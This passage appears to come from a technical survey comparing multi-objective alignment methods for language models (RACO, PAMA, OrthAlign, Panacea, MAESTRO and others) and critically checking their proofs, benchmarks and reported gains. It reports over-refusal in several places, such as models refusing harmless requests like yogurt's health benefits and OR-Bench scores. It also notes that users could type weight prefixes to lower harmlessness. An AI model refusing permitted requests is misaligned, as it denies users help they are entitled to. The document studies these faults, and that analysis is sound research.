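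The team tested RACO on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. Each pair had a human label for the better summary and an automatic label for the more concise one, which was always the shorter. The two labels disagreed in 60% of the pairs. The team trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with RACO and compared it with DPO on a weighted sum of the losses and with AMoPO, another method without reward models. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured how strongly each model favoured the summary that was better on quality and the one that was better on conciseness. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality score, but only RACO also improved its conciseness score.

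Each pair contributes σ(z) to these scores, where z is the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the winner and the loser. If the objectives disagree about the winner, one gets σ(z) and the other gets σ(−z). These always add up to one, so a gain for quality on such a pair is an equal loss for conciseness. When both averages rise, the joint gain must therefore come from the pairs on which the labels agree. RACO may have learned more from those pairs, but it can't have resolved the conflict in the others.

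The safety experiments scored new responses, so replies could be better than either response in the data. When asked for an explicit sex scene, a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness simply refused. A model trained with equal weights also refused, but offered to write a romantic scene instead.

GPT-5.1 then compared RACO's responses with those of the two baselines for two Qwen3 and two Gemma 3 models. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%, and less than half in three of the eight pairings of model and baseline. With a weight of 0.2, its lowest win rate was 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that the judge prioritized harmlessness, while RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. The percentages are all consistent with 166 comparisons per pairing, few enough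 that a rate of 53% could easily be chance.

### Working with advantages instead of gradients

MGDA needs the inner products of gradients with billions of entries. He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, avoids computing these by using advantages. An advantage is how much better or worse a response, or part of one, scores than the training algorithm expected. PPO makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. For any single response, the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore lie along the same line and differ only in size and sign, so one number per objective is enough to compare them.

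PAMA first sets negative advantages to zero. It then chooses the coefficients that minimize (Σ c_i A_i)², where A_i is the advantage on objective i. The solution puts all the weight on the smallest advantage. If a response has advantages of 0.5 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, training reinforces it with a strength of 0.2. If the advantage on harmlessness is instead −0.3, it becomes zero, and so does the combination. If the rule were applied to each response separately, the model would learn nothing from responses on which the objectives disagree.

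He and Maghsudi calculate that with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, MGDA needs about a trillion operations to find its coefficients, compared with ten for PAMA. This reduction applies only to choosing the coefficients, since the ordinary update still has to run through the whole network. PAMA also minimizes an upper bound on the quantity MGDA minimizes. Its convergence proof treats the policy as a single number, which fits one response but not a batch of different prompts.

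In an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rewards were for positive sentiment and response length. Over eight runs, PAMA did better on both rewards than a fixed weighted sum. MGDA-UB, an older approximation of MGDA, did no better than the fixed weights.

Pareto-Lenient Consensus, another method based on advantages, is meant to escape poor stationary points. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that a model sometimes has to get worse on one objective for a while before it can improve on all of them. The model that refuses every medical question is a plausible example, because it might give some bad answers while learning to give good ones. The method therefore reduces the penalty for a loss on one objective when the others gain.

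For each token, or word fragment, the program adds up the weighted advantages of the other objectives and scales the result to get a surplus S. If an objective's own advantage is negative and S is positive, the program multiplies that advantage by

m = 2σ(−S/τ)

As the surplus grows from near zero, the penalty falls from almost its full size to almost nothing. The temperature τ sets how quickly it falls. Tan and colleagues got their best results with τ between 0.01 and 0.05.

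At those settings, the rule is very lenient about losses on one objective. With two objectives, S is the other objective's advantage. Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.1 on helpfulness and −5 on harmlessness. With equal weights, the weighted sum is −2.45, so ordinary training would strongly discourage the token. With τ = 0.01, m is about 0.0001, the harmlessness penalty almost disappears, and training makes the token slightly *more* likely. The value of m does not depend on the size of the loss. The method is just as lenient about lost helpfulness, but a developer may not want to treat the two objectives alike.

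Tan and colleagues expect the leniency to fade as training approaches a good compromise, but their definition of a trap also fits good compromises. They define a trap as a stationary point where the other objectives could still gain substantially at the expense of one. At a stationary point of the weighted sum, the gain available at objective k's expense is w_k · ‖g_k‖, which is zero only if that objective's gradient or weight is zero. In the toy model, the best equal-weight compromise is (0.8, 0.2), which no other point dominates, yet it looks like a trap by this measure because the available gain is 0.5 × 2.26 = 1.13.

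The method could still work as a way of exploring. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 rated the method's responses 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for GAPO. Without the leniency rule, training levelled off at lower rewards. But the results varied erratically with τ. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two scores totalled 2.68 at τ = 0.01, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from escaping traps rather than from luck or tuning.

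### OrthAlign: separate directions for each objective

The methods so far combine the objectives at every step. OrthAlign, which Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OrthAlign*, trains on them one after another and tries to keep later training away from the parameter directions that earlier training used. It relies on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that restricts the change to each parameter matrix to a small number of patterns, 16 in this case. With harmlessness first and helpfulness second, it works like this:

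1. The developer trains the model on harmlessness, which changes each matrix by some amount ΔW.
2. A singular value decomposition, the operation that TSVM uses in merging, sorts the patterns in ΔW by strength. The strongest are supposed to carry what the model learned about harmlessness.
3. The program looks for weak directions that later training can use. It raises the strength of k of them to the average of the strong ones and checks how far the model's reward on safety data moves. It keeps the largest k for which the change is within a set tolerance.
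4. The developer trains the model on helpfulness, and the program projects every update onto the chosen directions, which are perpendicular to the strong ones.

In the two-parameter example, suppose training on the first objective used the direction (1, 0). OrthAlign would then reduce g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The inner product of this vector with g₁ is zero, so a small step along it leaves the first objective unchanged. PCGrad makes the same projection but recalculates it from the current gradients at every step.

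Lin and colleagues claim "theoretically guaranteed conflict elimination". They report an average gain of 13.96% over the best-performing methods on three objectives, but their results table shows leads of only about 4% to 8% over the best baseline in each setting.

### What orthogonality can't separate

The main guarantee is the paper's Theorem 1. It assumes that the gradient of a safety score g lies entirely within the protected directions, so an update Δθ perpendicular to them has no first-order effect on g. That leaves the curvature. The theorem gives

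g(θ + Δθ) − g(θ) ≤ ½ · λ · ‖Δθ‖²

where λ is the largest curvature outside the protected directions. The paper defines g as a score for which higher is better. As printed, then, the inequality limits how much *safer* an update can make the model, and the proof runs the same way. It gives no limit on how far safety can fall.

The theorem assumes that the curvature is never negative, which would rule out a second-order fall in safety. But a safety score near its maximum normally curves downward, so this amounts to assuming the conclusion. The inequality would make sense if g measured harm. It would then limit the rise in harm, which is presumably what Lin and colleagues intended.

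Even with that correction, the guarantee is local because it uses a quadratic approximation that holds for small steps. The bound applies to each update, so the possible harm adds up over a long training run. If λ is 0.2 and each update has length 0.1, one update can add at most 0.001 to the harm score, but 10,000 updates can add 10. The theorem also protects the directions in which the safety score curves most, while the algorithm protects the strongest patterns in ΔW. These directions may overlap, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

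A larger problem is that two objectives can conflict over the same response even when their parameter updates are orthogonal. When someone asks for the lethal dose of a painkiller, the reply either gives the figure or leaves it out. If helpfulness training makes giving it more likely, leaving it out becomes less likely by the same amount, whichever parameters changed. OrthAlign can protect harmlessness on this prompt only by preventing helpfulness training from having that effect. It can do more to prevent side effects, such as when training on questions about tax forms weakens refusals to help plan robberies.

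Side effects seem to be a large part of the problem. When Lin and colleagues added the projection to ordinary DPO, Llama-3's harmless rate rose from 71.24% to 93.84% and its helpfulness win rate from 60.24% to 65.71%. If the projection had only shifted the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, one of these rates would have fallen.

But some conflict remains. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of directions helpfulness training could use from 12 to 26, the harmless rate fell from 93.80% to 81.34%. By default, the check in step 3 also allows the safety reward to drop by up to a third, which would be unnecessary if the directions didn't interfere.

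The order of training also matters. With harmlessness first, the model finished with a harmless rate of 88.07% and a helpfulness win rate of 71.12%, compared with 92.69% and 61.87% with helpfulness first. Lin and colleagues call this robust because the averages of the two scores are close. However, training on helpfulness alone had given a win rate of 77.23%, and the later harmlessness training, which was supposed to preserve that result, lowered it by about 15 points.

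## Training one model to follow a stated trade-off

A model trained with fixed weights gives every user the same compromise. Suppose the pharmacists from the first section, who put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and the parents, who put 0.2 on it, each supply half of the preference labels. The average weight is 0.5, so training selects model B. Both groups score B at 6.0 by their own weights, but the pharmacists score A at 7.0 and the parents score C at 7.0. If the pharmacists supply 80% of the labels, the average weight is 0.68 and training selects A, which the parents score at 4.0.

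Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, prove a general version of this. They assume that labellers agree on how helpful and how harmless each reply is and differ only in how they weight the two. Training on the average of the labellers' rewards is then the same as training with the average of their weights, which may match no labeller's own. In practice, a reward model may not learn that average, because it is fitted to the labellers' choices and not their scores. If one labeller's score gap between two replies is 4 and another's is −1, the average gap is 1.5, but a model fitted to their pooled choices would learn a gap of only about 0.5.

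A developer could train a separate model for each group, but the number of possible trade-offs grows quickly. Ten objectives with weights in steps of 0.25 allow 715 weight vectors. The alternative is to train one model that takes the weight vector as an input.

### Target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, which Yang, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), turns the weights into scores for the model to aim at:

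1. Reward models score every response in a dataset. The program rescales each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, writes the response's scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to imitate the response. Bad responses are useful here because they show the model what a low score looks like.
2. Few responses in the dataset score well on every objective, so the model writes more. Each prompt sets the maximum target for all objectives except one, which gets a random target. The program discards replies that fall below the 70th percentile on every objective and trains on the rest, along with original data that passes the same filter.
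3. When someone uses the model, the program converts their weights into targets. With M objectives, a weight of at least 1/M sets the target to that reward's maximum. A smaller weight w_i sets it to r_min + M · w_i · (r_max − r_min).

If both rewards run from −2 to 2, weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness give targets of 2 and −0.4. The developer has to know each reward's range to calculate these targets. A simpler rule, which would give 1.2 and −1.2, produced worse frontiers.

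Gu and colleagues object that an objective's target stops changing once its weight passes 1/M, where M is the number of objectives. With three objectives, the weights (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) and (0.35, 0.45, 0.2) therefore produce the same prompt, even though users who choose them disagree about which objective matters most.

With Llama-2 7B and five weight vectors, weighted-sum RLHF took 1,477.1 GPU hours, rewarded soups took 622.7, and Rewards-in-Context took 153.2. Rewards-in-Context also had the best frontier, but the results were scored by the same reward models whose scores it had learned to reproduce. *Which Preferences to Train On?* rescored several methods' replies with reward models that none of them had used in training. The Rewards-in-Context frontier then fell well inside those of the reinforcement learning methods.

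### Weights inside the network

Panacea puts the weights into the parameters. Like OrthAlign, it fine-tunes with LoRA. In each matrix, eight of the LoRA patterns are the same for every user. Each objective also has a pattern of its own, whose strength depends on the weight w_i:

W = W₀ + Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ + s · Σ w_i u_i v_iᵀ

The first sum contains the shared patterns and the second contains the objectives' patterns. For each batch, the program draws a random weight vector, sets the strengths to match, and trains the model on the weighted sum of the objectives. It also learns the scale s separately for each matrix. Fixed scales between 1 and 0.00001 all gave much worse frontiers.

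After training, the parameters move along a straight line as the weights change. The model at (0.5, 0.5) is exactly the average of the models at (1, 0) and (0, 1), as in a rewarded soup. Unlike a soup, which trains only the endpoints, Panacea also trains the mixtures.

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire frontier, but they assume most of this result by assuming that the model can reach the best possible policy for every weight vector. In the toy model from the section on merging, the best compromises lie on a curve, so no straight line passes through all of them.

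Their experiments used BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. With RLHF on a first-generation Llama model, Panacea had a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for rewarded soups. It also beat 11 models trained separately for different weight vectors. With DPO, Panacea barely led rewarded soups (0.322 against 0.319). On ten objectives, Panacea scored 0.12 and rewarded soups 0.01, which Zhong and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude better. That description exaggerates the difference, because making every side of a ten-dimensional box 28% longer multiplies its volume by about 12.

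### Weights with DPO

*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents MO-ODPO, which writes the weights into the prompt as text. The model produces two replies, and the program labels the one with the higher weighted reward as better. Suppose that, for the painkiller question, the first reply scores 8 on helpfulness and 3 on harmlessness, and the second scores 3 and 9. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the first wins by 7.0 to 4.2. With the weights swapped, the second wins by 7.8 to 4.0. Training on both labels teaches the model to answer differently under different weights. If one reply had scored higher on both objectives, it would have won under any weights, and the pair would not have taught the model to follow them.

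MO-ODPO also needs each reward's bounds for rescaling, because otherwise the reward that varies most would determine most labels. Gupta and colleagues report that their method dominates existing baselines on two benchmarks. When *Which Preferences to Train On?* reimplemented it with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, changing the reward weights barely changed the results, even after four epochs. The paper attributes this to its own setup, since the original work used a larger model and full fine-tuning. A smaller model may rarely produce two replies that differ in the way the method needs.

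COS-DPO works with a fixed dataset instead. Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) developed it partly for Amazon's product search, where different teams want different trade-offs. Each training step draws a weight vector, feeds it to the model, and minimizes the weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses. In a language model, these weights mask a block of numbers that precedes the prompt.

The developer can also change β after training. To multiply β by c, the program combines the trained model's score s with the reference model's score s₀:

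s_new = (1 − 1/c) · s₀ + (1/c) · s

With c = 2, the new score is halfway between the two. Combining the scores is simple for a ranking model, which scores each product separately. For a language model, combining them one token at a time only approximates combining them for whole responses.

| Method | Where the weights enter | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | Prompt, as target scores | Each reward's range and a rule for setting targets |
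| Panacea | Singular values in each adapted layer | A modified form of LoRA |
| MO-ODPO | Prompt, as text | Each reward's bounds |
| COS-DPO | Mask on a prefix | Preference labels for every objective |

### Which weights to train on

MO-ODPO and COS-DPO draw their training weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter α_i for each objective. With two objectives and α = (1, 1), all weightings are equally likely, so 20% of samples give one objective a weight above 0.9. That share falls to about 0.2% with α = (5, 5) and rises to about 41% with α = (0.5, 0.5).

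The best α depends on the objectives. *Which Preferences to Train On?* compared three settings on Anthropic's data. Of these, α = (5, 5) gave the best frontier for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness and humour it gave the worst, and the model's behaviour hardly varied with the weights. Gupta and colleagues also had to tune α, and their best value was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on the other.

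Rarely sampled weights can also lose out, just as a small group of users can when training maximizes an average.

### MAESTRO: sampling the worst-served weights

MAESTRO, which the same paper introduced in October 2026, adjusts α during training. It starts with every α_i at 1 and repeats these steps:

1. The program samples eight weight vectors and adds each to a different prompt as text, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", with a short description of each objective. The model answers.
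2. Reward models score the answers. For each objective, the program converts an answer's score into a value between 0 and 1 that shows how it compares with the other seven. It then combines these values using the answer's weights to get a result R.
3. The program updates α to make weights with low results more likely. For each objective, it computes g_i, the average of (R − R̄) · (log w_i − E[log w_i]), where R̄ is the batch's average result, and multiplies α_i by exp(−ηg_i). If answers with a high weight on humour did badly, g is negative for humour and its α rises. If answers with balanced weights did badly, every α tends to rise and later samples cluster near the centre.
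4. The program samples weights from the new distribution for 64 more prompts. The model answers these, and PPO trains it on the weighted rewards with a KL penalty.

The paper calls the rule in step 3 an adversary because it searches for weights on which the model does badly, while PPO trains the model to do better. The comparison in step 2 keeps a reward with a large scale from dominating the choice of α, so the developer doesn't need to know the rewards' ranges. PPO still trains on the raw rewards, so their scale affects training.

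A model can score low on some weights without needing more training on them. Choosing the best of models A, B and C gives a weighted score of 7.0 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, but only 6.0 when it has a weight of 0.5. A perfect model would therefore still do worst on balanced weights, and the rule would keep sampling them. Comparing each result with the best achievable score would fix this, but finding that score would require the separate training runs that MAESTRO is meant to avoid. The drift toward the centre can't fully explain MAESTRO's good results, however, because MAESTRO also did well on helpfulness and humour, where sampling near the centre had failed.

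### Results and cost

In the experiments, Llama-2-7B was trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on Anthropic's data and BeaverTails, and for quality and faithfulness on Reddit summaries. The table gives hypervolumes averaged over five random seeds, and its two dialogue columns use BeaverTails. The GPU hours are for helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails.

| Method | GPU hours | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Summaries |
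|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

According to the paper, MAESTRO took less than half the GPU hours of the fastest baseline and about a tenth of those used by weighted-sum RLHF, which took 101.94 GPU hours to train models for 11 weight vectors. That is about 9.3 GPU hours per model, roughly the same as one MAESTRO run, so a developer who needs only one trade-off would save almost no compute by using MAESTRO.

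MAESTRO also had the best worst-case result across the trade-off weights. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its lowest weighted reward was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for Bone Soups, the best baseline. The five-seed averages exclude weighted-sum RLHF, but MAESTRO matched or exceeded it on the plotted dialogue frontiers.

On summaries, MAESTRO led in hypervolume, but by far less than the variation between its seeds. Its average weighted reward was 0.604, behind Panacea (0.670) and Bone Soups (0.645), and three of the four baselines did better at their worst weights than MAESTRO did at its worst. The summary objectives are the nearly independent ones from the section on data selection, so there is little trade-off to follow. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries whatever the weights.

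The paper's baselines may also have been weaker than they could be. Bone Soups was run without its extrapolation step because the released code tuned that step on data that overlapped with the training set. Panacea had to be reimplemented, and the new version did worse than rewarded soups on BeaverTails, the dataset on which Zhong and colleagues had found Panacea far ahead.

Even so, MAESTRO seems to have learned something general about following weights. The team took a model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness and changed only the prefix, to helpfulness and humour. Its replies covered a range four to five times as wide as that of a model given the same prompts but not trained on weights.

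### Who sets the weights

Users must express their preferences as a vector of weights, which is hard to interpret without examples. When MAESTRO was asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed some if helpfulness had all the weight. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer. A parent, for example, could choose among these replies much more easily than among sets of weights.

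The labels can also mislead, because a weight on "harmlessness" is a weight on a particular reward model. On Anthropic's data, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused to explain the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training had rewarded such refusals, while a reward model not used in training penalized them. The problem affected every method in the comparison.

Someone also has to decide which weights to allow. Yang, Pan and colleagues warn that malicious users could put harmful targets into the prompt, and MAESTRO's training includes weight vectors that put almost no weight on harmlessness. A company could write the prefix itself and require a weight of at least 0.3 on harmlessness, but a user might still type a different prefix in a message, and the model has learned to follow such text. Panacea is safer in this respect because it sets the weights through singular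 values, which a message can't change. With either method, a developer could leave unwanted weights out of training.

A method can raise the hypervolume by covering a frontier more evenly, without moving it. For example, adding model B to the specialists A and C raises the hypervolume without making A or C better. Some of MAESTRO's gains could come from more even coverage. In theory, a model that takes weights as input can at best match the optimal policy for each weight vector. If it beats separately trained models, as Panacea did, those models must have fallen short of the attainable frontier. Loosening the KL penalty can also help, since it changes what is attainable. MAESTRO's frontiers improved when the penalty's coefficient was halved for two objectives, but those runs also had twice the target KL divergence, and the paper acknowledges that part of the gain may come from the larger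 KL budget.

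## How the families compare when tested side by side

Most experiments so far compare a new method with a few others, using models and tests that its inventors chose. To compare whole families, researchers have to start every method from the same model and run the same tests. Yang and colleagues did this for data selection and merging, comparing three ways of choosing data with twelve existing ways of merging and their own method, RESM.

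They sorted their ten preference datasets into five groups by what the labels cover: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, they trained one expert on each group with DPO and combined the five. For data selection, they trained one model per method, using the mixture or subset that method produced. They ran both approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. These models had already been through alignment training, so the benchmark measures how much further a method can improve them.

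Each objective had its own tests:

- *Helpfulness* is the average of eight tests. Seven measure accuracy in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. In the eighth, MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 prompts from 1 to 10.
- *Honesty* is the share of replies to 500 prompts from HaluEval-Wild in which GPT-4 finds no hallucination.
- *Harmlessness* is the average of the safety test SaladBench (1,817 prompts) and the over-refusal test OR-Bench (1,319 harmless requests). Higher is better on both.

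The table gives the normalized gain, the average percentage change in these three scores.

| Method | Family | Gain on Llama-3 | Gain on Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic mixture | Data | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| ArmoRM | Data | 7.68% | 1.21% |
| Hummer | Data | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Rewarded soup | Merging | 9.60% | −0.16% |
| DELLA with TIES | Merging | 11.10% | 0.69% |
| TSVM | Merging | 13.00% | 2.45% |
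| RESM | Merging | 14.97% | 3.36% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is the better approach. The best merging methods beat the best data method on both models, but not all merging methods do. On Llama, the twelve existing merging methods range from 0.49% to 13.00%, and seven of them score below about 9.3%, well short of Hummer's result. Hummer's figure may be too high, though, because its printed averages on Llama are higher than its individual scores imply. Recalculating from those scores gives about 8.8%, so either the averages or some of the individual scores must be wrong.

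### Where the gain on Llama comes from

RESM's 14.97% gain on Llama is the average of its gains of 1.41% on helpfulness, 8.79% on honesty and 34.72% on harmlessness, so harmlessness contributes more than three-quarters of it. The harmlessness gain came from answering more harmless requests. RESM's OR-Bench score rose from 26.97 to 69.27, which means the merged model answered about 560 more of the 1,319 harmless requests. Its replies did not become safer. Its SaladBench score fell slightly, from 91.16 to 89.92, which means it gave about 23 more unsafe replies to the 1,817 prompts.

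Most developers would welcome that exchange, though many would call it a gain in helpfulness. The label matters because the paper's helpfulness score barely measures how a model treats its users. The score comes mostly from exam questions. MT-Bench hardly affects it because the paper averages MT-Bench's grade out of 10 with seven percentages, so even a perfect grade would raise Llama's helpfulness score by only about 0.2 points.

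The ranking on Llama depends heavily on OR-Bench. If SaladBench alone measured harmlessness, Breadcrumbs, a merging method that discards both the largest and the smallest parameter changes, would rank first with a gain of 4.2%. Plain averaging (3.3%) and rewarded soups (3.1%) would also rank above RESM, which would gain about 2.9%. Hummer would gain 2.5% and TSVM 1.3%, while DELLA with TIES would go from a gain of 11.10% to a loss of 1.3%.

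OR-Bench belongs in the comparison because over-refusal is a real fault, and a model that refuses everything would score well on a safety test alone. But the calculation shows that the Llama ranking mainly reflects how well each method corrects this fault in one model. Mistral started with an OR-Bench score of 74.68, so it had much less room to improve, which probably explains most of the difference between the two columns of gains. RESM's lead on Mistral is small but more robust, because it would rank first among the data and merging methods even without OR-Bench.

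Ordinary training also reduces Llama's over-refusal. A single DPO run on the two datasets labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored 58.86 on OR-Bench and gained 9.68% overall, more than eight of the thirteen merging methods did. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained first on data labelled for helpfulness and honesty, then on the data labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. This gained 13.00%, the same as TSVM in the main comparison. On Mistral, however, the single run lost 2.35% and the two-stage run lost 1.09%, because honesty fell sharply in both cases.

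### What the averages hide

On Mistral, every data and merging method in the main comparison lowered the honesty score. Data selection lowered it by at most 0.35%, RESM by 1.08%, and DELLA with TIES by 9.76%. None of the resulting models matches or beats the original Mistral on every objective, so the gains in the table involve a trade-off that the average hides. A developer who cared mainly about honesty would have little reason to prefer RESM to Hummer.

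In the benchmark, training on honesty data alone lowered the harmlessness average only because the models refused more harmless requests. It raised the SaladBench score of both models, from 91.16 to 92.18 for Llama and from 78.07 to 83.98 for Mistral. Honesty training therefore conflicted with willingness to answer, although Yang and colleagues report that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other.

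Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RESM improves helpfulness less than the data methods do on Llama. They suggest that nearly all preference data contains some judgement of helpfulness, whatever its label, so every expert learns its own version of helpfulness. These versions can conflict when the experts are combined. For instance, one expert may have become better at writing code but worse at answering common-sense questions. A method designed to separate honesty from harmlessness wouldn't necessarily prevent such conflicts.

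### A table with all three families

Lin and colleagues compared OrthAlign with data selection, merging and algorithmic balancing. Their models had learned to imitate good answers but had not yet trained on preferences. In the main experiment, training covered harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. A language model judged helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and TruthfulQA tested whether the model repeats common misconceptions. These are the results for Llama-3 with UltraFeedback as the source of helpfulness and truthfulness data:

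| Method | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73 | 50.00 | 53.41 | 50.04 |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.69 | 70.93 | 67.03 | 63.55 |
| Rewarded soups | 56.15 | 60.00 | 64.59 | 60.24 |
| TSVM | 68.65 | 66.75 | 63.51 | 66.30 |
| KnOTS | 82.30 | 63.73 | 61.78 | 69.27 |
| RS-DPO | 80.57 | 71.92 | 63.87 | 72.12 |
| MODPO | 56.46 | 71.42 | 65.79 | 64.55 |
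| SPO | 58.42 | 71.08 | 64.22 | 64.57 |
| OrthAlign | 87.30 | 71.57 | 66.58 | 75.15 |

KnOTS is a merging method that aligns the experts' LoRA updates before combining them. SPO is a version of MODPO that trains on one objective after another. RS-DPO, the only data-selection method, uses rejection sampling and trains on the pair with the largest reward gap among eight replies.

This table doesn't support a general ranking of the families. RS-DPO beats all three merging methods here, but TSVM beat all three data methods in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. With Mistral and a different dataset, HelpSteer2, TSVM averaged slightly higher than RS-DPO (67.58 against 66.54).

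OrthAlign matched or beat five of the seven trained baselines in the table on all three measures, which is stronger evidence in its favor than its higher average. The exceptions are RS-DPO, which was slightly more helpful, and ordinary DPO, which was slightly more truthful. The averages mostly follow the harmless rate, which varies by 35 points among the trained models, compared with 12 for helpfulness and 5 for truthfulness.

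Each method also appears at only one setting. Lin and colleagues ran MODPO and SPO with equal weights on all objectives, although a developer could choose other weights. In their experiment with two objectives, MODPO had a harmless rate of 49.50% and a helpful win rate of 79.00%, while OrthAlign had 88.07% and 69.93%, so neither method was better on both. With more weight on harmlessness, MODPO might have matched OrthAlign or fallen well short of it, but we can't tell which from results at one setting.

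Huang and colleagues provide a second table of this kind in their paper introducing a method called MORA, but it isn't independent confirmation. Their comparison on three objectives repeats Lin and colleagues' figures for every baseline and for OrthAlign, and the two papers share three authors (Liang Lin, Junhao Dong and Kun Wang). Reusing results is reasonable when the setup is the same, but any flaw in the original runs affects both papers.

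The two-objective results give some reason to worry about this. Huang and colleagues report a harmless rate of 60.38% and a helpful win rate of 67.32% for rewarded soups on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues report exactly the same numbers for HelpSteer2 and lower ones for UltraFeedback. On what looks like the same task, MODPO's harmless rate is 49.50% in one paper and 69.42% in the other, a larger difference than many of the gaps between methods.

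### Separate prompts for each objective

Both tables also have a weakness in how they measure conflict. AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, so a model can get a perfect harmless rate by refusing all of them. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests, where a helpful reply is rarely dangerous. A model that can tell the two kinds of prompt apart can therefore score high on both without writing a reply that balances helpfulness against harm.

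Lin and colleagues' results show how a system could get a high average score even if none of its models had learned to handle conflicts between harmlessness and helpfulness. In one of their experiments, a model trained only on harmlessness had a harmless rate of 90.38%, and another trained only on helpfulness had a win rate of 77.23%. If a program sent the AdvBench prompts to the first model and all other prompts to the second, the pair would average 83.8, compared with 79.6 for OrthAlign trained on the same data. But if a user asked for the lethal dose of a painkiller, the program could only send the question to a model that tends to refuse or to one that tends to comply.

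Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones is still a useful skill. Most real requests are plainly harmless, and an assistant that answered those and refused requests for robbery plans would already be better than many of the models in these experiments. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that reward models trained on both objectives may work largely by making this distinction. OR-Bench makes it harder because its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, but each of these prompts still has one right response, which is to answer.

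An experimenter has to score the same reply on both objectives to see a conflict. Huang and colleagues did this for their starting model. Its replies to prompts from a safety dataset were usually safe, but more than 30% received the lowest of five helpfulness scores. However, the team went back to AdvBench and AlpacaEval when comparing trained models.

### Noise, tuning and judges

Some differences between methods are too small to interpret. RESM's lead over TSVM on Llama is 1.97 percentage points, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from honesty, where RESM scored 58.20 and TSVM 56.20, a difference of ten replies on a test of 500 prompts. Sampling error alone gives a score near 56% a margin of about four points either way, and a new training run would add further variation. Yang and colleagues plotted results for several random seeds only for RESM and for DARE with TIES, both on Mistral, and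 RESM's results were more stable.

Tuning can also favour one side of a comparison. For the experts, Yang and colleagues tried four values of β and two learning rates, then kept the best model for each group of datasets. For the heuristic mixture, they tried three ratios of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data, and the best was usually one to ten. If the methods get different numbers of attempts, some of the winner's lead may come from tuning. OrthAlign's training order is another choice that can favour one side.

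The judges are another source of bias. GPT-4 Turbo labelled eight of the benchmark's ten datasets, and GPT-4 models then scored three of the tests. A method that fits those labels closely may score well partly because it has learned GPT-4's preferences, including any bias toward long answers. The overlap is more direct for MORA, since Huang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B to separate safe replies from unsafe ones when they built its training pairs, and the same classifier then measured its harmless rate.

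All the models in these comparisons have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models handled two objectives at once better than smaller ones did, so methods that reduce conflict could have less of an advantage in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would include prompts on which the objectives conflict. An experimenter could have the reference model write several replies to each prompt, score them on both objectives, and keep the prompts with a high conflict rate. The most informative of these are prompts where the conflict can be resolved, such as the request to lose ten kilos in two weeks. The experimenter would have to pick them out separately, because prompts with unresolvable conflicts, such as requests for robbery plans, also have a high conflict rate.

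On those prompts, the test should count how many replies are good on both objectives at once. Suppose two models each give 60 helpful replies and 60 safe replies to the same 100 prompts. Their separate averages would be equal, even though all 60 of one model's helpful replies could also be safe, while as few as 20 of the other's could be.

Each method would also need to produce a frontier, by varying the weight vector or whatever other setting controls its balance. If a method yields only one model, the experimenter can still check whether that model lies outside the other methods' frontiers. The comparison should record each model's KL divergence from the reference model.

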